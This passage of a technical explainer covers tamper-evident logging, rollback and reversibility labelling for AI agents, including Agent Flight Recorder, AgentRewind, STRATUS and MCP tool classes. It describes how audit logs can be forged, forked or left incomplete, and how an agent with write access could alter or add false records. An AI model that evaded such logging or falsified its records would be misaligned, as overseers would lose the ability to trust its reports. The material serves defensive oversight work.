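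A proof for one record among four needs two extra hashes, one among eight needs three, and each further doubling of the log adds one. A proof for one record among a million needs about 20, since 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and they don't reveal the other records to the auditor. The auditor still has to get the root from somewhere an intruder can't change.

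### How Agent Flight Recorder works

Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and an outside copy of the trees' roots. When an agent makes a tool call, the recorder intercepts it and writes a record in a format that allows only one encoding of any given content. JSON, the usual format for logs, allows several. For example, two programs might list the same fields in a different order, and the hashes would then differ even though the records meant the same thing.

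The recorder can encrypt the full content and store it separately. The chain contains only a hash of the content and a few details, such as the tool's name and the time. After a set number of records, usually 100 in the tests, the recorder closes an epoch (one batch of records) and builds a Merkle tree from it. It hashes the tree's root together with the previous epoch's result:

R_t = H(M_t, R_(t-1))

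M_t is the root of the tree for epoch t, and R_t is the value that the recorder publishes on a blockchain, a public record maintained jointly by many computers. Each published value depends on the previous one, so a missing epoch breaks the sequence. A proof for one record in a batch of 100 requires seven hashes from the tree and the previous epoch's published value.

Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that an intruder takes over the agent's machine at some point and then edits, deletes or reorders records. The intruder may also fork the log by creating two histories with the same beginning and showing each to a different person. The design protects epochs whose values the recorder published before the break-in. It can't guarantee records written afterwards, and records in an unfinished epoch are vulnerable too. At one action a second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of records unprotected.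 An operator who wants to rewrite recent events can also delay publication, so somebody has to check that new values arrive on time.

### What the tests found

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions of the recorder on artificial logs, adding one feature at a time. The table gives the results for logs of 10,000 records. A microsecond is a millionth of a second.

| Version | Median time per record | Bytes per record | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
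|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 microseconds | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| With the fixed format | 6.0 microseconds | 476 | 0% | 0% |
| With the hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 microseconds | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With the blockchain | 47.6 microseconds | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record. The paper describes these totals as what the system "adds", but the increase over the plain log is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Either time is small compared with a request to a database on another machine, which typically takes hundreds of microseconds or more. Closing an epoch takes around 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare the blockchain transaction, which a working system could do in the background. The pattern was similar on 38 real actions from a coding agent, so speed is not a good reason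 to reject the design.

The detection rates come from limited tests. Agent Flight Recorder tested each type of attack at ten positions in the log, so 90% means nine out of ten. The hash chain missed changes to the last record because no later record contained its hash. The intruder in these tests apparently didn't recalculate the later hashes, as a competent one would, or replace the stored Merkle roots. An intruder with full control of the machine could do both, and then the versions with only a chain or Merkle trees would detect nothing. The log's length was also an exact multiple of 100, so its last record was in a finished epoch.

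The fixed format also made the log easier to search. A text search for safety checks in the plain log returned 79 results, only one of which was relevant. Searching the corresponding field returned only the relevant one. However, the researchers wrote the incidents and queries themselves, and a mature logging product would also allow searches by field. A company can get this benefit from the format alone, without any cryptography.

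### Blockchain or an ordinary witness

The fork result depends on an outside witness, a person or system that stores the latest hash where the operator can't change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that an append-only log run within the operator's systems still requires trust in the operator. The witness could be a customer who receives the hash by email every hour, or a locked storage bucket in an account the operator doesn't control.

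Another option is a timestamping service, which signs a hash together with the current time. This proves that the hash existed then, but the service would also sign the hash of a second, conflicting history. An operator could collect timestamps for both and later present whichever suits them. A transparency log makes this harder because it is a public list that only allows additions, and anyone monitoring it can see both hashes. The web already uses such logs for the certificates that identify websites. Agent Flight Recorder's blockchain also makes conflicting entries public, and it accepts the earlier one.

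Bindschaedler and colleagues write that, of the versions they tested, only blockchain anchoring let a neutral outsider verify the log. It was also the only version with any outside witness. They didn't test a timestamping service or a transparency log, so their results show the value of an outside witness but not of a blockchain in particular.

With a blockchain, the two sides don't need to agree on a witness in advance, and the published values survive if the operator goes out of business. But an auditor still has to know which account belongs to the operator, and needs the original record and its proof. If the operator loses the records, the published values prove only that some log existed.

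Publishing the values is affordable. For 100,000 records in batches of 100, it would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine computation measured on a test network with assumed prices. For a small company, running a blockchain account securely is probably a greater burden than the cost of publishing.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and they accept that companies with an agreed auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a transparency log. PocketOS and Railway had a business relationship and could have agreed on a witness. A blockchain would be more useful to strangers, but even they could use a public transparency log if both trusted it. So most agent owners don't need a blockchain, as long as they send the latest hash to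 someone else.

### Actions missing from the log

None of these methods can show that the recorder captured every action. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. If an agent finds a token in a file and sends a request by a route the recorder doesn't monitor, the chain will still be valid even though the request is missing.

Zhao proves that no analysis of the log alone can solve this. Suppose an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval, and logs both. Now suppose it also sends a third email without approval and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer in both and can't confirm that a person approved every email. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they are identical too.

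Proving a violation is easier. If an independent mail server shows that the agent sent an email missing from a complete list of approvals, that one email disproves the claim that a person approved everything.

*Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them, only the software running the agent wrote the agent's record. When AI models and people examined such records, they could name what had gone wrong in up to nine out of ten runs, but even the best noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. A second record, kept outside the software running the agent, made it possible to find both omissions and additions. Zhao reports that in this work, a hash chain over the software's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while the outside log caught all 28.

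A company can apply this by checking its agent's log and its cloud provider's audit log for entries that appear in only one of them. If the agent's log contains four deletions and the provider's contains five, an agent may have made the fifth without logging it, the log entry may have been lost, or a person may have made the deletion using the same account. Zhao would leave the question open until another record identifies the sender. An ID that appears in both logs would often do so. The provider's log can also have omissions. For example, Microsoft fixed a gap in Copilot's audit logging in 2025.

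Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls in a protected part of a processor, which can prove to outsiders that it is running the published program. This would make it harder for an operator to switch off the recorder secretly. The researchers haven't built this yet.

Even a complete log can contain false statements. It can prove that a model wrote "I panicked" at 14:31, but not that panic caused the deletion. Similarly, a signature proves that the holder of a key approved something, but, as Surapani and colleagues point out, adding more cryptography can't prove that the person understood and intended the result. In the bookshop's record, Okafor's approval is genuine, but he didn't know he was approving a deletion in production.

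### Logs that the agent can write to

An agent that works with its user's permissions can usually edit any log file the user can. Even without bad intentions, an agent asked to free up disk space might well delete a folder of large log files.

The recorder should therefore run under a separate account, preferably on another machine, and the agent should have no permission to change old records. Letting the agent add records is also risky because it could add false ones, so it is better for the program that executes the tool calls to write the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which a service outside the agent's machine decides whether to allow each call and adds the outcome to a hash chain. An administrator with enough rights could still rewrite the whole chain, so the service also provides the latest hash for storage elsewhere.

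### Secrets, personal data and storage

Tool calls can put passwords, tokens, customers' addresses or whole documents into the log. The recorder should replace passwords and tokens with labels such as `secret-12` before it stores anything, because removing them later changes the record, and that normally breaks the chain.

Both Agent Flight Recorder and aiAuthZ avoid that problem by chaining a hash of the content instead of the content itself. When the retention period ends in aiAuthZ, the service erases the encrypted content but keeps the rest of the record, and logs the erasure as a new event. Auditors can still check the chain and see what the service decided, but nobody can read the erased content in that log.

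The remaining hash can still reveal the erased content if that content is easy to guess. If it was only a phone number, anyone with the hash could hash every possible number until one matched. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, and erasing that value too, prevents this.

Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each record with its own key, so an auditor investigating three records out of a thousand receives only three keys. The recorder calculates these keys from a key for the epoch, which it calculates from a master secret. Deleting a record's key doesn't reliably erase the record, because anyone with the epoch's key can recreate the deleted key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy or replace the epoch's key material. But as they describe the calculation, the master secret could recreate the epoch's key as well. Deleting the encrypted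 content and all its copies would be more reliable.

Storage costs depend mostly on how much content the operator keeps. An agent that makes 10,000 tool calls a day would produce about 5 megabytes of log a day at 512 bytes per record, or less than 2 gigabytes a year. If the average call also returns 20 kilobytes of text and the operator keeps all of it, the total rises to about 75 gigabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a full year's log would cost about $1.50 a month, or $1,500 a month for a thousand agents.

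An operator can reduce this by keeping full content for calls that change something and only hashes for calls that read. Agents often read far more than they change, as Amazon's Kiro team found, so the reduction could be large. But an investigator can't tell from a hash what the agent read, such as the outdated wiki page behind one of Amazon's incidents. The operator could keep the content of reads for a few weeks, subject to any legal retention period, and the smaller records for much longer.

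## AgentRewind and STRATUS: restoring a saved state and reversing actions one by one

An owner can use a complete log to see what an agent did, but somebody still has to undo it. AgentRewind, a research system for agents that work on files, does this by restoring a saved state. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, starts from the current state and reverses the agents' actions one at a time.

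### How AgentRewind goes back

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools. Before each call to the model, the software saves a checkpoint containing matching copies of the agent's context and workspace. The context is all the text the model receives, including the task, its own earlier outputs and the results of its tool calls. The workspace is the folder the agent works in. The software saves the workspace as a commit in a separate Git repository, as Gemini CLI does, but it also covers steps that only run shell commands.

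The agent gets two extra tools. The first lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each. The second returns to a chosen checkpoint and requires a note for the next attempt, such as which idea failed and what to try instead. The software then stops the agent, restores the files, and starts a new process with the old context plus the note. It reads the earlier model outputs and tool results from its log, so nothing from before the checkpoint runs again.

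### A run with six damaged files

One test task involved Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The agent had to repair the code that reads FITS files, a common format for astronomical images, and then catalogue a set of images. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged because the repaired library was supposed to reject them.

The agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, repaired the library correctly but then ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which made the program overwrite the six files with valid images. At that point, the agent had met eight of the task's ten requirements.

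It then rewound to the checkpoint just before the catalogue step. This restored the six original files, kept the library repairs, and removed the failed attempt from the context. The note recorded the damage the setting had done. On the second attempt, the agent chose the right setting and met all ten requirements.

Zhuang and colleagues gave the same task to agents that couldn't rewind. One made the same mistake and carried on from the damaged state. It created new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents didn't match the originals, and the agent finished with nine requirements met. Another agent started from scratch after every failure. Each restart restored the six files but also discarded the library repairs, and after 26 restarts the agent had met only eight requirements.

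### Restoring only the files or only the context

If the software had restored only the files, the catalogue would be gone but the context would still include a record of the agent creating it, so the agent might skip that step. If the software had restored only the context, the latest entries would show that the agent had just repaired the library and that the six files were intact. The agent would have no reason to check them before building a catalogue from the overwritten versions.

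Zhuang and colleagues measured both errors with GPT-5.4 on a set of 82 tasks. The agent completed 87.8% of them with full rewinding, 65.9% when the software restored only the files, 43.9% when it restored only the context, and 62.2% without any rewinding. Erasing the agent's memory of a mistake without undoing the damage was therefore considerably worse than not rewinding. Claude Code's option to restore the files and keep the conversation resembles the files-only version, though a person can then tell the agent what has changed.

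The note matters almost as much. Without it, the success rate fell to 51.2%, probably because the agent often repeated the plan that had just failed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar problem in 95 failed runs of other agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. An AI model classified these runs, so the counts are approximate. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through a run and became visible much later, so an agent may have to return to a much earlier state.

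But a note can mislead the agent, for example by recording that the database server is running, which was true in the abandoned attempt but may be false after the rollback. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, criticise AgentRewind for not tracking which remembered statements are still valid, and for relying mostly on the agent to notice that it is stuck. Their method has a model review the run at intervals and excludes the agent's current state from what it remembers. They report success rates up to 6.57 percentage points higher on average than those of the methods they compared it with.

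### Results and costs

The 82 tasks come from MettleBench, which Zhuang and colleagues built from five existing collections of engineering problems. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program checks them in order and reports the first one that fails. A run ends when the agent meets every requirement or fails the same one five times in a row. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

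| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Carry on, with a second model checking each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind helped most on long tasks. With the smaller model, its advantage over starting the task again was not statistically significant. The low score for checking each action is weak evidence of how well approval by people would work, because the checker was a small model and the software also blocked an action whenever it couldn't read the checker's reply.

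MettleBench probably favors AgentRewind, since many of its tasks include steps that ordinary tools can't reverse, such as rewriting a project's Git history. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an independent set of 89 command-line tasks, agents completed 83.1% with AgentRewind, 78.7% by carrying on and 70.8% by starting again. The difference between AgentRewind and carrying on was about four tasks.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each one with and without rewinding. The agent rescued 15 with rewinding and 4 without it, so 35 still failed even with rewinding. In all these tests, a program alerted the agent that something was wrong, and the researchers name this dependence as a limitation. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder, for example, has no such program.

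Zhuang and colleagues don't report how much money or model usage the runs took. They also set no limit on time, steps or usage, so the higher success rate may have been expensive. Other studies often leave out such figures too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found only 27 that dealt with rollback. None of those 27 reported how often recovery succeeded, how much state it lost or what it cost. Zhuang and colleagues do report how often recovery succeeded.

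The "environment" that AgentRewind restores is only the workspace, and it skips some of the files there, including `.env` files, which often contain passwords. If the agent deletes a skipped file, rewinding doesn't bring it back. AgentRewind also doesn't cover running programs, network requests or changes to outside services.

### Saving running programs in milliseconds

Running programs have a state too. If a test server has loaded a settings file into memory and the software restores an older version of the file without also restoring the server, the server keeps using the newer settings. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that saves and restores files and running programs together.

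Older sandboxes can save and restore state, but slowly. In the researchers' tests with coding agents, E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save a checkpoint and 425 to restore one, while CubeSandbox took 840 and 644. Much of this work is unnecessary, because an average step changed only 12.2% of the programs' memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes. It stores files in stacked layers. To save a checkpoint, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it for later changes. To go back, it switches to the earlier stack. It also keeps a frozen copy of running programs in memory and restores them from that copy. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds and happens while the agent is waiting for the model anyway. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the frozen copy is no longer in memory.

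Faster saving and restoring matters much more for agents that try many solutions and go back after each failure than for someone recovering from one accident, who would not notice the difference between two milliseconds and half a second. In such searches, saving and restoring took only 1% to 2% of the total time with DeltaBox, compared with 39% to 51% with the other systems. Like AgentRewind, DeltaBox can't restore a database on somebody else's server.

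### From sagas to STRATUS

For changes outside the agent's own machine, software usually has to counteract each action separately. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces agent systems that do this to the saga, a pattern that database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987.

Databases group related changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. While a transaction runs, the database may lock the data it uses, so a transaction that lasts an hour can hold up everyone else for an hour. A saga splits the long transaction into short ones, T_1 to T_n, and gives each a compensating action, C_1 to C_n. If the saga has to stop after step j, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

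T_1, T_2, ..., T_j, C_j, ..., C_2, C_1

Because the database releases its locks after each short transaction, other people can keep working, but they can also see and use the result of T_1 before C_1 reverses it.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to repairing cloud services. Several agents detect a fault, find its cause and try to fix it. The system puts every action it executes on a stack, a list from which it takes the latest entry first. It measures the severity of the fault before and after each limited batch of actions. If the severity has not increased, it keeps the changes. Otherwise, an undo agent works back through the stack, reversing each action, and the system can try another repair from a state no worse than before. The researchers call this rule transactional no-regression.

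Suppose an online shop has three active alerts, and severity is the number of alerts. The agent raises the payment service's memory limit and moves the service to another server, and the number of alerts then rises to five. The undo agent moves the service back and then restores the old limit, which should return the shop to three alerts. Next, the agent corrects a wrong network address, and one alert remains. The system keeps this change even though the shop is not fully repaired.

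The rule depends on how well severity is measured. An agent could clear a full-disk alert by deleting old backups. If severity were measured only by the number of alerts, the rule would allow the deletion because that number would fall. If the undo agent did have to reverse the deletion, an entry on the stack would not help without another copy of the backups.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two collections of cloud faults. With various models, its success rate in repairing faults was at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents. An operator can't tell from this ratio how often a repair fails, since an increase from 20% to 30% and one from 60% to 90% are both 1.5 times. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, cites only these benchmark results for STRATUS. For other operations agents, it cites reports of production use, including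 one agent that helped with more than 3,000 incidents in a year, but the companies that built those agents wrote the reports.

### Where compensating actions come from

In SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng published in 2025, the language model decides how to reverse each action. It writes these compensating actions while it plans the task, before anything runs. If a step fails, the software runs them in reverse order, and separate agents check the work. Because the model writes the compensating actions, the system can handle tasks that no developer foresaw. But the model can make the same kind of mistake in a compensating action as in the original plan, such as refunding a price without the tax.

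*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) uses ordinary code for recovery instead of the model. The code reads a log of completed actions and looks up a compensating action for each one. Tools declare these compensating actions through MCP, the same standard Railway uses to offer tools to agents. A payment tool, for example, might pair `charge_card` with `refund_payment`. Recovery then no longer depends on the model's judgement in an emergency, but RAC offers no protection for tools that don't declare these pairs.

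For databases, software can often work out how to reverse a change. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places a program between the agent and the database. When the agent changes or deletes rows, the program saves their old contents, runs the agent's command, and then records which rows the command affected. The three steps form a single transaction, so the command can't take effect without the information needed to undo it. To reverse the command, the program writes back the old rows or deletes the ones the agent added. It refuses to run commands it can't reverse.

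Planarian combines these compensating actions with saved copies. Each restore point, called a statepoint, contains a snapshot of the agent's files and running programs and records the agent's position in the list of database requests. A rollback reverses all later requests, latest first, and then restores the files and programs. This prevents mismatches, such as a local report listing database changes that no longer exist.

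In a test with 50 database tasks, saving a statepoint after every request and rolling back added 3% to the total time. Guo and colleagues claim that Planarian improves task quality by up to 15 times, but that figure comes from a Mario game in which the agent could return to an earlier point after losing. In two other games, the agent's score was 1.4 times as high. Database commands are the only outside actions the prototype can reverse, so it could not refund a card payment. It also keeps the agent's context and adds a message about the rollback, whereas AgentRewind removes the failed attempt from the context. The researchers didn't compare the two approaches.

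### A membership, a payment and an email

Suppose a gym's agent signs up a new member, Dana. It adds her to the customer table, charges her card $60 and sends a welcome email. It then tries to reserve the locker she ordered, but no lockers are free, and the gym cancels the membership. The table shows how the software would reverse the three completed steps, starting with the last.

| Completed action | Compensating action | What remains |
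|---|---|---|
| Welcome email | A second email about the cancellation | Two emails in Dana's inbox |
| $60 charge | $60 refund | Two entries on her card statement, a few days without the money, and perhaps a fee for the gym |
| Customer record | Deletion of the record | An unused customer number, and any copies in other systems |

The order matters because the customer record may contain Dana's email address and the payment number. If the software deleted the record first, it might not be able to send the refund or the second email. Strict reverse order isn't ideal either, because the software would email Dana about the refund before issuing it, and the refund could still fail. It would be better to refund the money, confirm the refund, send the email and delete the record last.

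The gym could also avoid most of the repair by changing the order of the agent's actions. If the agent reserved the locker first and sent the email last, the failure would happen before there was anything to reverse. Tool labels that show which effects can be undone would help an agent plan this way.

Restoring a saved state would not solve Dana's problem. If the software returned the agent to a checkpoint from before the charge, the bank would still have a record of the charge but the agent's context would not, so the agent might charge her again. Wang and colleagues warn that agents restored by current checkpoint systems can repeat payments in this way. AgentRewind's note would prevent this only if the agent remembered to mention the charge. The software could prevent it more reliably by keeping a list of completed outside actions separate from the checkpoints and adding that list to the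 context after every rollback.

Commercial products have the same limit. Rubrik's Agent Rewind, released in August 2025, takes snapshots of systems that the company's monitoring product already covers, such as customer databases, according to IT Brew. It might therefore restore or remove Dana's record, but her payment falls under the limit that a Rubrik executive admitted for bank transfers.

### When the payment provider doesn't answer

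Suppose the agent sends the request for $60 and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The request may have been lost on the way, or the provider may have charged the card and its reply was lost. The agent sees the same timeout either way. *UndoBench* (2026), which tests agents' ability to recover using 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios, illustrates this problem with a lost payment reply.

| What happened | The agent retries at once | The agent checks with the provider first |
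|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | One charge | It finds no payment and sends the request again: one charge |
| The provider charged the card, but the reply was lost | Two charges | It finds the payment and continues: one charge |
| The provider is still processing the request | Probably two charges | It waits for a final answer: one charge |

One quick check may not be enough, as the last row shows. If the agent looks after five seconds, finds no payment and tries again, Dana may still pay twice. The agent should wait until the provider confirms that the payment succeeded or failed. It can only check this if it sent a reference, such as the membership number, with the original request.

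Many payment providers also accept an idempotency key, a label that identifies one payment. If a second request has the same key, the provider returns the first result instead of charging the card again. Ordinary programs store the key and resend an identical request. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model rewrites the request when it retries, so the new version may differ and the key may no longer match. The software around the model should create the key once, save it before sending the request, and attach it to every retry.

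A timeout can also leave the charge off the undo stack if the software adds an action only after it gets a success message. A later reversal will then delete Dana's record without refunding her. Planarian, for example, adds a compensating action to its undo log only after the request succeeds. A payment system should log the charge as "uncertain" before sending the request and resolve that entry before reversing anything else.

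### Edits made after the agent's mistake

So far nobody else has touched the data. Suppose a bakery delivers to cafés in the north on Tuesdays and to cafés in the south on Thursdays. At 10:00 its agent wrongly moves three cafés, Alba, Brio and Corso, from the north zone to the south zone. Before anyone notices, staff make four changes to the same table:

- At 10:20 Priya corrects Alba's phone number.
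- At 10:40 Tom changes Brio's delivery day from Tuesday to Thursday, because the table now lists Brio in the south.
- At 11:00 Lena moves Corso to the west zone, because the café has a new address.
- At 11:10 Lena adds a new customer, Duna.

At 11:30 the staff discover the agent's mistake. They can restore the whole table to its state at 09:59, restore only the three rows the agent changed, or repair individual entries.

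| Entry | Whole table returned to 09:59 | Three old rows written back | Selective repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alba's zone | North | North | North |
| Alba's phone number | Old number, wrong | Old number, wrong | New number |
| Brio's zone | North | North | North |
| Brio's delivery day | Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday, if staff find the link |
| Corso's zone | North, wrong | North, wrong | West |
| Duna | Missing | Kept | Kept |

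Full rollback discards three correct changes. Writing back the old rows keeps the Duna change but still loses Priya's and Lena's edits to Alba and Corso. Planarian restores rows this way, and Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent uses. That assumption is reasonable for a database that belongs only to the agent, but not for a table that a whole office edits.

For a selective repair, staff need the old and new values of every entry the agent changed. They restore an old value only where the table still contains the agent's value. Alba and Brio are still in the south zone, so staff return them to the north. Corso is now in the west, so somebody has changed it since the agent did, and it stays there. If the agent's log lacks the old values, staff can get them from a copy of the database as it was at 09:59.

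Tom's change is harder to find. Once the zones are corrected, Brio is in the north but still has a Thursday delivery. The database's log shows that Tom changed the day at 10:40, but not that he changed it because of the zone. To find such links, software has to record what people and programs read before they write. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, a 2010 paper by Taesoo Kim and colleagues that Guo and colleagues cite, describes a system that uses such records to repair hacked computers. The system reverses the attacker's actions and reruns the legitimate actions they had affected.

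Software can't rerun Tom's decision the way it can rerun a program. A record of everything on his screen would also produce false links, because it would include Alba's phone number, which had nothing to do with his edit. The software could instead list every later change that might depend on the agent's mistake, and the staff could then ask Tom whether his edit did. If Brio has already missed a Tuesday delivery by then, the bakery will have to correct the table and also give the café an extra delivery or a refund.

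## Reversibility Classes: labelling tools by whether their effects can be undone

In *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint of 17 November, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose labels that would help an agent like the gym's choose a safer order for its actions. They sort tools into five classes, from those that change nothing to those whose effects nobody can undo. The software running an agent can look up a tool's class before each call and decide whether to ask a person first.

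### The hints that tools already carry

Agents often call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that Railway uses. An MCP server is a program that lists tools for the agent and runs the agent's calls. The server's developer can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. According to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), the software running the agent can use these hints to decide, for example, whether to ask for confirmation.

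The table pairs the definitions in Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* with invented examples. The two actions in each row would have the same hint, but the owner could undo only one of them.

| Hint | Meaning | Owner can undo | Owner can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only: no | The tool can change something | Renaming a file | Wiping a disk that has no backup |
| Destructive: yes | It can do more than add new data | Moving a file to the recycle bin | Erasing the only copy of a file |
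| Idempotent: yes | Repeating the same call has no further effect | Switching a setting off | Deleting a customer's only record |
| Open-world: yes | It can deal with outside people or systems | Booking a table with free cancellation | Publishing a trade secret |

A tool marked as non-destructive can still have effects that can't be undone. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could reasonably mark it as non-destructive, although the sender can't take it back. The idempotent hint helps an agent decide whether it can safely repeat a call after a timeout, not whether the call can be undone.

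The hints can also be false, since a dishonest developer can mark a deletion tool as read-only. MCP therefore requires software to distrust a tool's hints unless it trusts the server that provides them. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists several draft proposals for new annotations. It also leaves open whether a tool's hints should be able to change between calls.

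### Five classes

The examples below are tools that Waghmare and Sufi tested, and the last column gives the rules they suggest.

| Class | Recovery | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Showing the changes staged in Git | Act |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can come back | Committing changes to Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
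| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Unstaging changes in Git | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Running any write command on an SQLite database | Never act alone |

R3 also includes changes to passwords, access rights and the availability of a service. A tool that can run any write command is in R4 because a command could destroy data that exists nowhere else. Sending information to outsiders is also in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

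An action belongs in R1 only if somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or used the changed version. An action whose old values are logged meets the first condition but may not meet the other two.

The program that Waghmare and Sufi tested is less strict than their suggested rules. It asks for approval of calls in R2, R3 and R4, and leaves R0 and R1 to the permissions the user has already set.

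### Arguments, defaults and saved copies

Calls to the same tool can belong to different classes depending on their arguments. Each tool has a base class for the broadest effect it can have, and its record can add rules for narrower uses. The software applies the first rule that matches. For example, a file-editing tool may have a preview option that shows a change without saving it, and a rule can place calls with that option in R0. If the option is missing or has an unexpected value, the call keeps the base class.

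A rule should describe a specific safe call, because checking for dangerous words is unreliable. In a database, `SELECT` normally reads data, but `SELECT remove_old_orders()` could run a stored function that deletes orders. A rule that placed every command beginning with `SELECT` in R0 would allow that deletion.

The software assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise. If the tool comes from a trusted server, the software can instead estimate the class from the tool's MCP hints. Read-only tools go in R0, and other tools that reach outside systems go in R4. Tools that work only within a closed system go in R3 if they are destructive and R1 if they aren't. MCP uses the most cautious defaults for a tool without hints, so such a tool also goes in R4.

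An owner can move a call to R1 by having software save the earlier state first. Suppose an agent wants to overwrite `prices.csv`, a file with no version history. The owner has declared what the software will save, how to restore it and how long to keep the copy. If the software confirms the save, the agent can overwrite the file, and the log records where the copy is. If the disk is full and the save fails, the call returns to its original class and the agent has to wait for approval.

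The saved copy covers only that file. If saving new prices also updates the shop's website, customers may see them, and the owner can't use the copy to justify an R1 label. Waghmare and Sufi's program checks for a confirmation but leaves the owner's own software to make the copy and test whether it is complete.

### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi's registry contains labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They drafted the labels with AI help and placed 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4.

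Their program gave the expected class in all 738 rule checks, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so a mistaken rule would have passed. The result shows only that the program follows its rules on these inputs.

The comparison with MCP hints covered 481 tools. For 118 of these, about a quarter, the class estimated from the hints differed from the registry's label. Following the hints would have allowed an agent to use 20 tools without the approval that the registry requires, and would have required approval for 41 tools that the registry allows without it. Ten tools that the hints placed in R0 were in R4 in the registry. The labels are drafts, so either the label or the estimate could be wrong. The estimate also never produces R2, so it was bound to differ on all 13 compared tools that the registry puts in that class.

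The human review was weak evidence too. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 tools and left two unrated because he didn't have enough evidence. For 139 of the other 148, he approved an AI's suggested ratings in batches. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry's, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

The 51% match rate may make the registry look worse than it is, because Sufi's sample included every tool in R1 and R2, where most ratings differed. With the registry's actual mix of classes, the same results would give a rate of about 74%. But the disagreements in R1 are serious. The review moved 30 of its 31 tools to a higher class, and R1 is the only class in which the suggested rules let an agent change things without asking.

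### Trying to undo real actions

Waghmare and Sufi also ran tools on small test files, databases and web pages, then tried to reverse the effects. They chose cases likely to reveal problems, so the results don't show how often recovery works in general.

Restoring the whole saved copy of a file always removed the agent's edit, but it also erased anything a colleague had written since. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, kept the colleague's work if it was in a different paragraph. If the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

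The registry placed Git commits in R1 because a soft reset can move the project back by one commit. This worked for ordinary commits but failed for merges, in which Git combines two lines of work. During a merge, Git keeps marker files that identify what it is merging, and it deletes them when someone commits the result. The soft reset restored the project's files and its position in the history, but not the markers. Git would then treat the next commit as an ordinary one, and the history would no longer record the merge.

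A different failure occurred when a colleague committed after the agent. The soft reset removed the latest commit, so it removed the colleague's and left the agent's in place. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

In SQLite, the researchers reversed the creation of a table by dropping it. Some tables left an empty internal table behind, which is usually harmless and is the reason for choosing R2 over R1. If someone had added a row in the meantime, dropping the table deleted that row too. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two states would have counted the rollback as a success.

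A tool for write commands committed its changes before it returned, so a later `ROLLBACK` did nothing. The researchers could still restore the row because the old value had been saved. Their command left a colleague's newer value untouched, as in the bakery's selective repair.

The last experiment closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. The tests automated Safari differently, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. All three browsers lost text from a rich-text editor, but they all recovered the text if the page had saved every change on the computer. The registry places closing a tab in R3, but no single class fits every page and browser.

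### Whether the classes reduce approval requests

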